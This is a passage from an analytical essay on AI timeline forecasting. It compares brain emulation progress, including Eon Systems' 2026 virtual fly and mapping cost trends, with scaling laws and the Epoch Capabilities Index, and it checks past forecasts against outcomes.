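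Schons measures progress by multiplying the number of neurons recorded by the samples taken per second. In the 1980s, electrodes recorded about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 data points a second. Optical methods now record a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million data points. Schons calls this a thousandfold increase, but by his figures it is 20,000-fold, or one doubling every 2.8 years. Recording all of a mouse's neurons 200 times a second would mean collecting 14 billion data points a second, another 700-fold increase. At the same pace, recording methods would reach that rate in the early 2050s.

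Physics may prevent the trend from continuing that long. Optical methods work only near the surface of a large brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to be possible in the foreseeable future. They propose to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its activity, and then to infer the activity of mouse neurons from a dead mouse's brain. Researchers on the zebrafish project took a first step by recording 70,000 neurons in one fish before mapping the same fish's brain. Any mouse emulation in the next 15 years probably depends on this general approach, which Schons calls speculative.

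A map also shows a brain at only one moment, and biologists only partly know the rules by which synapses change with experience. A model without these rules might reproduce a few seconds of behaviour but could not form a memory. Schons requires an emulation to include these synaptic changes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report, set a lower bar for a "minimal" emulation. It needs nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, different types of cell, at least a simple model of each neuron, and time steps short enough to represent spikes, but it doesn't need to learn. Someone could therefore announce the first brain emulation even if it couldn't learn anything, so a forecaster who uses emulation as a milestone has to check which definition applies.

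### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video in which a virtual fly walks toward food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. Its executives described this as an uploaded fly. Shiu, who had made the 2024 feeding model, was by then Eon's head of engineering. He also co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, which discloses that he owns shares in the company.

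The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory signals from the body to the brain model and commands back to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but the program reads only a few, such as two for turning and one for forward speed. The team set by hand how strongly each affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The team calls the simulated fly's vision somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does, and says that learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

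Critics object that most of the impressive behaviour comes from the body. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the brain model only switches on movements the body can already perform, so even random signals could look like fly behaviour. The foundation promotes brain emulation, so it has no obvious motive to belittle the field. It wants developers to show that activity inside a model matches activity inside a living fly, for example in the neurons that act as the fly's compass.

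The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington that supports the objection. The group connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, and since worms have no legs, the ability must have come from the training rather than the worm's wiring. Srinivas Turaga, who studies fly connectomes at Janelia, thinks a random network might also have worked in Eon's system. Shiu told The Transmitter it was fair to say that Eon's model was not a full copy of a fly.

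The worm experiment is decisive about walking but less conclusive about how the fly chooses when to groom or eat. In Eon's demonstration, those choices depend on paths through the brain model from taste and touch neurons to command neurons. Shiu and colleagues had already tested those paths in 2024, without a body. Eon showed that existing models of a brain and a body can work together, but added little evidence that anyone has copied a fly's mind. A stronger test would be to scramble the connectome and check whether the behaviour disappears. That test would also be useful for the male fly's map, which software engineers soon used to run the video game Doom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

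### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the most careful early forecast, a 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century, and small-mammal emulation one or two decades earlier, if a model of neurons' electrical behaviour is detailed enough. Neither date has arrived. Zanichelli and colleagues find substantial progress since the roadmap in recording, mapping and simulation, including a roughly hundredfold increase in how much neural activity researchers can record at once. But nobody has yet built a working model of a very simple animal, which was one of the roadmap's earlier steps.

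In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, told a conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain in ten years. He led the Blue Brain Project, which had simulated about 10,000 neurons of rat cortex. In 2013 the European Union chose his larger Human Brain Project for funding that was expected to reach about €1 billion over a decade. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticizing the project's narrow aims and its management, and Markram lost control of it the following year. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced brain atlases, shared data and computing services, but no working model of a human brain.

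Markram's forecast failed by a wide margin. In 2015 Blue Brain published its detailed model of a piece of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons, nearly three million times fewer than a human brain has. The Fudan simulation reached the promised number of neurons five years late, but Markram had in mind a biologically detailed model that worked like a brain. He also expected to make up for the missing map by deriving the wiring statistically from tissue samples. That produces a plausible piece of cortex, but it can't recover the particular connections that store what an animal has learned.

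Emulating even the worm is still an open problem in 2026, although optimists expected it to be solved by now. David Dalrymple, who led a worm emulation project called Nemaload from 2011 to 2013, wrote in 2011 that he would be extremely surprised if the problem was still open in 2020.

Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that scientists would have reverse-engineered the human brain by the late 2020s, with detailed models of all its regions. He called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading a person. The first prediction has a few years left but will almost certainly fail, since researchers have yet to map a single complete region of the human brain at the level of synapses. He extrapolated from rapid progress in brain scanning and computing, which did continue. The forecast went wrong because Kurzweil, like Markram, assumed that understanding would grow as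 fast as data and computing power.

### Current dates for mouse and human emulation

| Source | Insect or fish larva | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, if electrical detail is enough | No date | About 2030 to 2040 | Before 2050 |
| Eon Systems, 2026 | Claimed in 2026 | 2028 | Long-term goal |
| Schons, 2026 | 2029 to 2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Neuron count trend, for the map alone | Fly complete | About 2064 | About 2110 |

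The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. This plan is not credible, because the American mapping programme aims to have scanned only a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Eon would have to guess most of the wiring in any model it built by then, as the Fudan researchers did.

Schons's dates deserve more attention because he explains what they depend on. He thinks an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could exist in three to eight years if funders provide about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for a human, so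 his latest date for a human emulation is in the 2090s.

His budget of tens of billions of dollars for a human brain looks low even by his own estimate. Elsewhere in the essay he multiplies the cost of a mouse map by a thousand and gets about $100 billion for the first human map, not including any modelling. The lower figure therefore assumes that mapping will keep getting cheaper after the mouse. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it wouldn't have any one person's memories or personality.

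Schons's central dates are close to those of the 2008 roadmap, so the expected arrival has not moved later in the 18 years since. This agreement gives the dates some support, but the two forecasts aren't independent, because Sandberg was among the experts Schons consulted. Schons doubts that AI will bring the dates forward much. It has already transformed proofreading, but researchers still have to prepare tissue, run microscopes and experiment on living animals, and chemistry and physics limit how fast they can do so. If he is right, and if AGI arrives around 2030 as the corrected compute model suggests, AGI will come before anyone has emulated a mouse.

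## Whether advances in neuroscience lead to advances in AI

If AGI is built before anyone has emulated a mouse brain, it will not have been built through emulation. Progress in neuroscience could still give early warning of progress in AI, but only if the two are linked in some other way. Neuroscientists might discover a method that AI researchers copy, or an unfinished emulation might prove useful as AI. Engineers might also learn from the brain's low energy use how much improvement is possible.

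### What AI has taken from the brain

The artificial neuron has the clearest biological origin. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), they were trying to explain the nervous system and laid the foundation of AI by accident. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network of such units that learned from examples.

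Convolutional networks, the kind that AlexNet used, came from research on vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond only to an edge at a particular place and angle. They soon found others that respond to the edge anywhere within a small region. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers of these two cell types in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar one to read handwritten postal codes. LeCun's network copied the visual cortex only loosely, because it applied the same small set of weights at every position in an image, whereas each synapse in a brain has its own strength.

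LeCun's network came 30 years after the 1959 finding and AlexNet 53 years after. Even a forecaster who had recognized the finding's importance could not have used it to predict when AI advances would arrive, because the lead was too long and too variable.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the theory came before the brain finding. Richard Sutton's temporal-difference method, published in 1988, predicts future reward and learns from the errors in its predictions. Leaving out the discount for later rewards, the formula is

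error = reward received + new prediction − old prediction

Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1. At first the program predicts 0, so the error is 1 when the juice arrives. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now occurs at the light and the juice causes none. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1. Wolfram Schultz had recorded a similar pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons. They fired at unexpected juice, later fired at the light instead, and went quiet when expected juice didn't come. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained the recordings with Sutton's equation. Sutton had based his method partly on psychologists' experiments on animal behaviour and had drawn little on the study of neurons.

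| Idea | In neuroscience | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-none neuron | By the 1920s | 1943 |
| Layers of feature detectors | 1959 | 1980 |
| Learning from errors in predicted reward | 1997 | 1988 |
| Replaying stored experience | 1994 | 1992 |
| Predicting a range of rewards, not just the average | 2020 | 2017 |

The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, was influenced much less by the brain. Its units are still simplified neurons, and "attention" is a term from psychology, but the mechanism it names is a weighted average that combines information from other words according to their calculated relevance to each word. Researchers working on machine translation had developed it in 2014. The transformer also dropped the loops used in earlier language networks, so that chips could process all the words of a training text at once. Brains are full of such loops, so the change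 made the design less brain-like. Large-scale training relies on backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how each parameter should change, and neuroscientists still don't know whether the brain does anything equivalent.

A 2026 LessWrong post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, sorts 20 major innovations in deep learning by how strongly neuroscience influenced them. It lists a strong influence on only the neural network and the convolutional network, a weak influence on five others, and none on the remaining 13. Other people would sort them differently. For example, the post counts dropout, a 2012 technique that switches off random units during training, among the 13, but *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Demis Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind, traces it to the randomness of real neurons. Even if dropout were moved to the weak group,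 the most recent innovation with a strong influence would still date from 1989.

### The dispute over borrowing more

Hassabis and colleagues thought neuroscience could help AI even after an algorithm has been invented, because finding that the brain uses the same algorithm gives researchers a reason to keep working on it. The dopamine result is a good example. Such a finding can redirect research effort, but its effect on the timing of AI progress is hard to measure.

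*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador et al., 2023) made the more ambitious case that human intelligence rests on abilities to perceive and move that animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years. It proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a real one, for example by building a dam as a beaver does. Robots still lag, which supports the paper's argument, but models have since advanced quickly at intellectual work without passing any such test, which counts against it.

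Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects people to copy the brain's high-level algorithms without low-level details such as spiking neurons. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* defines brain-inspired AGI as copying or reinventing those algorithms. Byrnes believes the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, while a few thousand specialized groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain supply innate drives. In his view, an engineer would need the learning algorithm but not a full account of the brain. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he explains why he thinks this might be the most plausible route to AGI.

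In *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he says only that researchers will probably succeed "sooner or later". Elsewhere he puts the chance that AGI is more than 20 years away at somewhat under 50%. He also contrasts language models, which he considers brilliant at applying existing knowledge, with brains, which work out new things. That contrast is harder to defend now that such models prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

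The best-known argument against borrowing from the brain is in Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision made early gains by building human knowledge into their programs, but then lost to general methods that improve with more computing. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to build in by hand. This is a strong argument against copying the brain's layout, but a weaker one against Byrnes's view, because a learning algorithm taken from the cortex could be the kind of general method that Sutton recommends.

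Some investors are funding brain-inspired AI anyway. The Astera Institute has committed more than $1 billion over a decade to brain-inspired AGI, as its co-founder Jed McCaleb announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026). Astera (2025) had already promised more than $600 million for neuroscience. McCaleb argues that current AI can't plan over long periods, learn continuously, or learn from a handful of examples as people do. The claim about planning now looks weakest, since models complete tasks that take people hours. Flourish, a startup backed by Jeff Bezos, has $500 million to look for the brain's "core algorithm", according to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*.

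The American government's plan is slower. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025) describes a ten-year NeuroAI programme that would scale up successful approaches only in years six to ten, mainly for health. If year one is 2025, those years fall in the early 2030s.

### Do more capable models resemble the brain more?

If AI had to become more brain-like to improve, researchers could measure the resemblance and use it as an indicator. The most thorough attempt for vision is *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), which compared more than 600 models with eight sets of brain recordings from macaques and people. The subjects had viewed between 135 and 70,000 images, depending on the dataset. For each model, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the brain's response to an image from the model's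 internal activity. They scored the model by the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new images, adjusted for noise in the recordings.

Scores rose with training compute but levelled off in all eight datasets. The fitted curves have roughly the form

score = E − A × X^(−α)

where X is the training compute and A and α are positive constants. As X grows, the last term shrinks toward zero, so the score approaches E but never passes it. More training images raised the score further than more parameters did.

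Brain-like design helped mostly when training was short. After very little training, CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops modelled on the visual system, scored well on resemblance to a brain, while vision transformers scored badly. With more training the gap narrowed, and transformers could overtake CORnet-S. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson, although the score doesn't measure skill at a task.

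For language, the evidence is less clear. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that better-performing models resemble the brain more in both language and vision, across models ranging from under 10 million to over a billion parameters. The relation is logarithmic, so each further gain in performance adds less resemblance. But larger models also have more internal values from which to predict brain activity, so they may score higher without having learned anything more brain-like. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews a study that controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions. With that control, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

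A forecaster can't use a score with these properties to judge how close AI is to human ability. Gokce and colleagues also found that the biggest gains came from fitting the formula to more brain recordings, which improves the score without changing the AI model.

### How AI makes brain maps affordable

AI's influence on neuroscience is much easier to see than the reverse. Google's flood-filling networks trace a neuron by starting at one pixel and finding all the others that belong to the same object. They are convolutional networks, a technique that began with research on the visual cortex of cats and is now used to map the brains of flies. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes an automated reconstruction of a female fly's brain in 2019 and a human-checked map of half a brain, with 25,000 neurons, in 2020. The complete male map followed this year, and people still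 spent years checking it.

Improvements in the software save human work. Google trained a program called MoGen on 1,795 mouse axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from neurons, and used it to generate millions of artificial ones. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that adding these to PATHFINDER's training data cut its errors by 4.4%, which would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to errors, proofreading the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years. That is close to the 3,300 implied by PATHFINDER's proofreading speed, though the two figures probably share some inputs. Another tool, *Probe-EM* (2026), reduced manual proofreading time by 33.4%.

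General-purpose AI may take over part of the checking. Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025), in *ConnectomeBench*, showed language models pictures of a broken neuron with two candidate fragments and asked which one, if either, belonged to it. Without special training, OpenAI's o4-mini chose correctly 82.8% of the time for fly neurons and 79.0% for mouse neurons. The models struggled to spot places where software had wrongly joined two neurons. The benchmark is useful mainly as a baseline for comparing these 2025 models with later ones.

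A larger connectome is therefore partly a sign that AI has already improved. Treating better AI and larger connectomes as separate evidence for short timelines counts some of the same progress twice.

### Partial emulations and the brain's efficiency

Whole brain emulation would be an expensive way to build AI, even if researchers knew how to do it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running a human brain would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, at no more than about five times human speed. The central estimate of $40,000 an hour is 40 to 200 times the cost of hiring a senior professional. It also estimates that, even with AGI's help, a human emulation would take roughly another year or longer, because people or robots would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and scan a brain.

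Partial brain emulations might affect AI sooner than complete ones. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers will extract some of the brain's useful algorithms long before they can copy a whole person, and that AI developers will use them. On this account, a complete emulation would come too late to serve as a warning. The essay concedes that ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon.

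In a comment on the essay's LessWrong version, Byrnes doubts that anyone could benefit from an emulation without understanding it. He points out that the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor. He argues that researchers would have to work out the brain's algorithm to make its methods efficient enough to use, and then they would no longer need the emulation.

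The brain also shows that intelligence can run on about 20 watts. Flourish says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That is roughly the ratio of their power ratings, since an H100 draws up to 700 watts. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, an H100 and a brain also perform a similar number of operations per second, so the brain runs only about 35 times as efficiently.

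The gap in learning is far larger. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. H100s running at their full rated speed would need almost 100 million kilowatt-hours to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4, about 28,000 times as much. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because evolution did some of the brain's learning in advance and a company can copy a trained model millions of times. Still, it suggests a lot of room for better methods. The brain's efficiency doesn't help predict when anyone will find them, because it was the same in 1950.

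### The value of $100 million

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also estimates how much neuroscience could speed up AI. It concludes that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The calculation assumes that neuroscience speeds up AI progress by 3% and that $100 million is 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience:

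0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

Using low and high values for both inputs gives a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The 3% is a judgment based on the list of 20 innovations and on how small neuroscience budgets are compared with AI budgets. The author considers 0% the most likely value. The author says the ideas are their own but that they used Anthropic's Claude extensively for rough calculations and writing. They add that the appendices, which include this estimate, are mostly Claude's work.

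The multiplication is right, and the conclusion holds even if the budget figure changes a lot. Elsewhere the post puts worldwide spending on basic neuroscience at $0.5 billion a year instead of the $1 billion to $2 billion used here, which would raise the answer only to about two days. The weak point is the assumption that neuroscience contributes at a steady rate. The post also considers a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that speeds up AI by five years. That averages one year per decade, or 10%, so $100 million would speed up AI by two or three days. An average is useful for deciding whether to fund a grant, but a forecaster who believes the 20% figure, which the author calls generous, has good reason to give more weight to early dates.

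IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, has already run one large experiment of this kind. In 2016 it launched Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), a programme of about $100 million that aimed to improve machine learning by studying the wiring of the cortex. The programme produced the cubic-millimetre map of mouse cortex, an excellent scientific resource, but no training method that leading AI developers are known to use.

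### Which discovery should change a forecast

A forecast of AI progress should change if a learning rule taken from the brain beats current training methods when both use the same data and compute. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison at several model sizes, because a method that works in small networks may fail in large ones. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several learning rules that are more plausible for real neurons than backpropagation. The rules worked on simple images of digits but did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

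The size of the advantage would determine how far to move the date. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, a rule that needed a tenth of the compute for the same performance would bring the date forward by about a year. The shift could be larger if the new rule gave models an ability that current training can't provide at any scale, such as learning continuously from a few examples.

A larger map alone would not justify any of these shifts, because it doesn't contain the brain's learning rule. Byrnes adds that if the cortex repeats much the same circuit everywhere, mapping all of it will reveal little about that circuit that smaller studies haven't already measured. He still wants whole-brain maps, mainly to find the neurons behind innate drives such as compassion. He thinks finding them would help make AI safe without making it much more capable.

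Maps become more informative when researchers combine them with other measurements. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study of the elephantnose fish that combined a connectome of part of its hindbrain with other data to explain how a circuit learns to predict what the fish will sense. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The study would bear on AI timelines if someone turned that circuit's learning rule into a training method that outperformed backpropagation.

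## Extrapolating scaling laws and benchmark scores

Forecasters who doubt that comparisons with the brain can predict the timing of AI progress usually extrapolate from past AI progress. They use a scaling law to estimate a model's text-prediction error from its training compute, and an S-shaped curve to estimate its benchmark score from either that error or the compute. Because models soon master any one benchmark, some forecasters also combine many benchmarks into an index that keeps rising after individual tests stop being useful.

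### From compute to prediction error

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Developers measure its error by how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) models a language model's loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The paper estimates E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. E is the error that no model can remove, because the next word is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow.

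Their Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives it an error of

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes 100 times the compute. This halves the part of the error that training can remove, bringing the total error to 1.81.

These laws have predicted well. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final error before training finished, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But error is a poor guide to what a model can do. A drop in error from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the typical probability of the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%, and nobody can tell from those figures whether the model can solve an equation.

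### From error to a benchmark score

Benchmark scores tend to stay near zero while models are too weak for the test, then climb, and then flatten near the top. The usual formula for such a curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is now the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Multiple-choice tests need a higher floor, since guessing among four answers gets 25% right, and tests with faulty questions need a ceiling below 100%.

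On this curve, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of a correct answer by equal factors.

| Rise in score | Odds before and after | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.020 to 0.042 | 2.0 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.111 to 0.136 | 1.2 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.111 to 0.250 | 2.3 |
| 90% to 95% | 9 to 19 | 2.1 |

A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore nearly as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%. Forecasters easily miss this. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists this mistake among the reasons his own forecasts were too slow.

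### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can track AI progress for only a short period. In Epoch AI's comparison of three mathematics tests, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. GPT-5, released two and a half years later, scored 91% on the mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, and that varying their difficulty widens the range but makes the measurement of each part noisier.

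The Epoch Capabilities Index links such tests through the models that took more than one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who answered different exam questions. They applied the S-shaped curve to every pair of model and benchmark:

score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

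A program starts every capability and difficulty at zero, then adjusts them and the slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with at least four benchmarks per model. A benchmark that strong models fail gets a high difficulty, and a model that does well on it gets a high capability. The program does not use release dates or compute, so the index's steady rise over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption.

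Only differences on this scale are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty score doesn't change the predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

An index value can be converted back into an expected score. GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 25% on FrontierMath. In a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra equates an index of 169 with a score of about 85%. A curve through those two points has a slope of about 0.15 and a difficulty of about 157.

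| Index | Expected FrontierMath score | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2% | |
| 140 | 7% | 5 points |
| 150 | 26% | 19 points |
| 160 | 61% | 35 points |
| 170 | 88% | 27 points |
| 180 | 97% | 9 points |

The best models have recently gained about 14 index points a year. At that pace, their FrontierMath scores would rise from 2% to 4% in about four months and from 10% to 20% in four and a half months, but from 10% to 12% in only five weeks.

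A single capability score hides differences between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's model 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, compared with 167 for software for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single score with four. The single score is still useful to forecasters because it predicts most benchmark results fairly well. Ho and colleagues used it to explain about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

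The index is least reliable at the two ends of a benchmark's score range. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests because so few models had yet scored well on them. At the other end, the curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so analysts have to replace perfect scores with something slightly lower. On a test with FrontierMath's slope, choosing 99.9% instead of 99% would change the capability implied by that one result by 15 points. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical model this year to estimate uncertainty better. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) finds that the index still depends on which value replaces 100%.

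The index also has no known threshold for AGI. Ho and colleagues extrapolated it to October 2028 and got a value equivalent to about 192 on the published scale. Nobody knows whether a model with that score would count as AGI, so the extrapolation doesn't predict when AGI will arrive.

### How well compute predicts scores

To connect the index to compute, Ho and colleagues used the formula

C = k × ln(F) + b

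where F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. With their estimate of 0.168 for k, ten times the compute adds about nine points on the published scale. That would raise a FrontierMath score from 10% to about 31%. Better algorithms added another seven points a year, equivalent to needing a sixth of the compute each year for the same capability.

That sixfold figure is twice the rate in the corrected version of Cotra's compute model, but it is very uncertain. The estimate of k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the yearly saving could range from nothing to fiftyfold depending on the family. Ho and colleagues also attribute any growth that compute doesn't explain to algorithmic progress, so the two contributions will always add up to roughly the observed growth, and this match isn't evidence for either estimate.

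Average scores across many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times the compute. His predictions missed by an average of 6 percentage points for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning problem, but by 18 points for individual tasks. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute, but GPT-4 reversed the trend on another test, where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones.

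Some benchmark scores jump suddenly as models get larger. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 25%, no better than guessing, while the largest scored 44%. A curve fitted to the three smaller models would have predicted no improvement.

The way people grade answers partly explains why steady improvement can look like a sudden leap, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80%, the score rises from 0.1% to 11%, and a further rise to 95% takes it to 60%. Forecasters can often predict the improvement if they give partial credit, but they still have to work out how often the whole answer will be right, because users need complete answers.

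Scores also mislead when a model's training text from the internet includes benchmark questions and their answers, a problem called contamination. To measure it, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, though the leading ones scored about the same on both sets. FrontierMath's problems are private, but *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and has access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions.

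Training toward a popular benchmark also inflates scores, and Epoch AI has some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Such practices hardly change the growth rate if they inflate every year's scores equally, but they look like faster progress if they become common partway through a series.

### The speed-up after 2024

The worst failure of extrapolation in recent years came from a change in the growth rate. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by 6 points a year before September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterward. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared that month. A 20-point gain takes more than three years at the old rate and less than a year and a half at the new one.

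Ho and colleagues calculated that extrapolating the trend as it stood in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The gap between the extrapolation and actual scores has kept widening. Continuing Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models to November 2026 gives about 146, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

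The date of the change is less clear than its size. Ho and colleagues, and later Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimated that the growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model was released. But when Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a stronger case by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking which best predicted later data. On the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. A fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts at each machine-learning task and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so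 it could have missed one. The three measures that showed a speed-up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so reward a model for correct ones during training. Progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that benchmark extrapolations far exceed what models achieve in real research.

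### Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

A forecast that names a date can fail because the trend changed or because the forecaster expected progress to be faster or slower than the trend. To tell which, one has to work out what a plain extrapolation would have given at the time. If the trend changed, that extrapolation would have missed too.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, organized a contest in which professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% and thought it would take until 2025 to reach about 50%. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% by June 2022. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%.

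Extrapolating from model size would have produced a much larger error on MATH than the forecasters made. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2021, they calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% if scores kept rising with size as they had so far. Minerva passed 40% with 5.4 × 10^11 parameters, but size was not the only change. Google had trained it on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers. With a single answer per problem, it scored 33.6%. MMLU had hardly any trend to extrapolate, since only the largest GPT-3 model had scored above chance.

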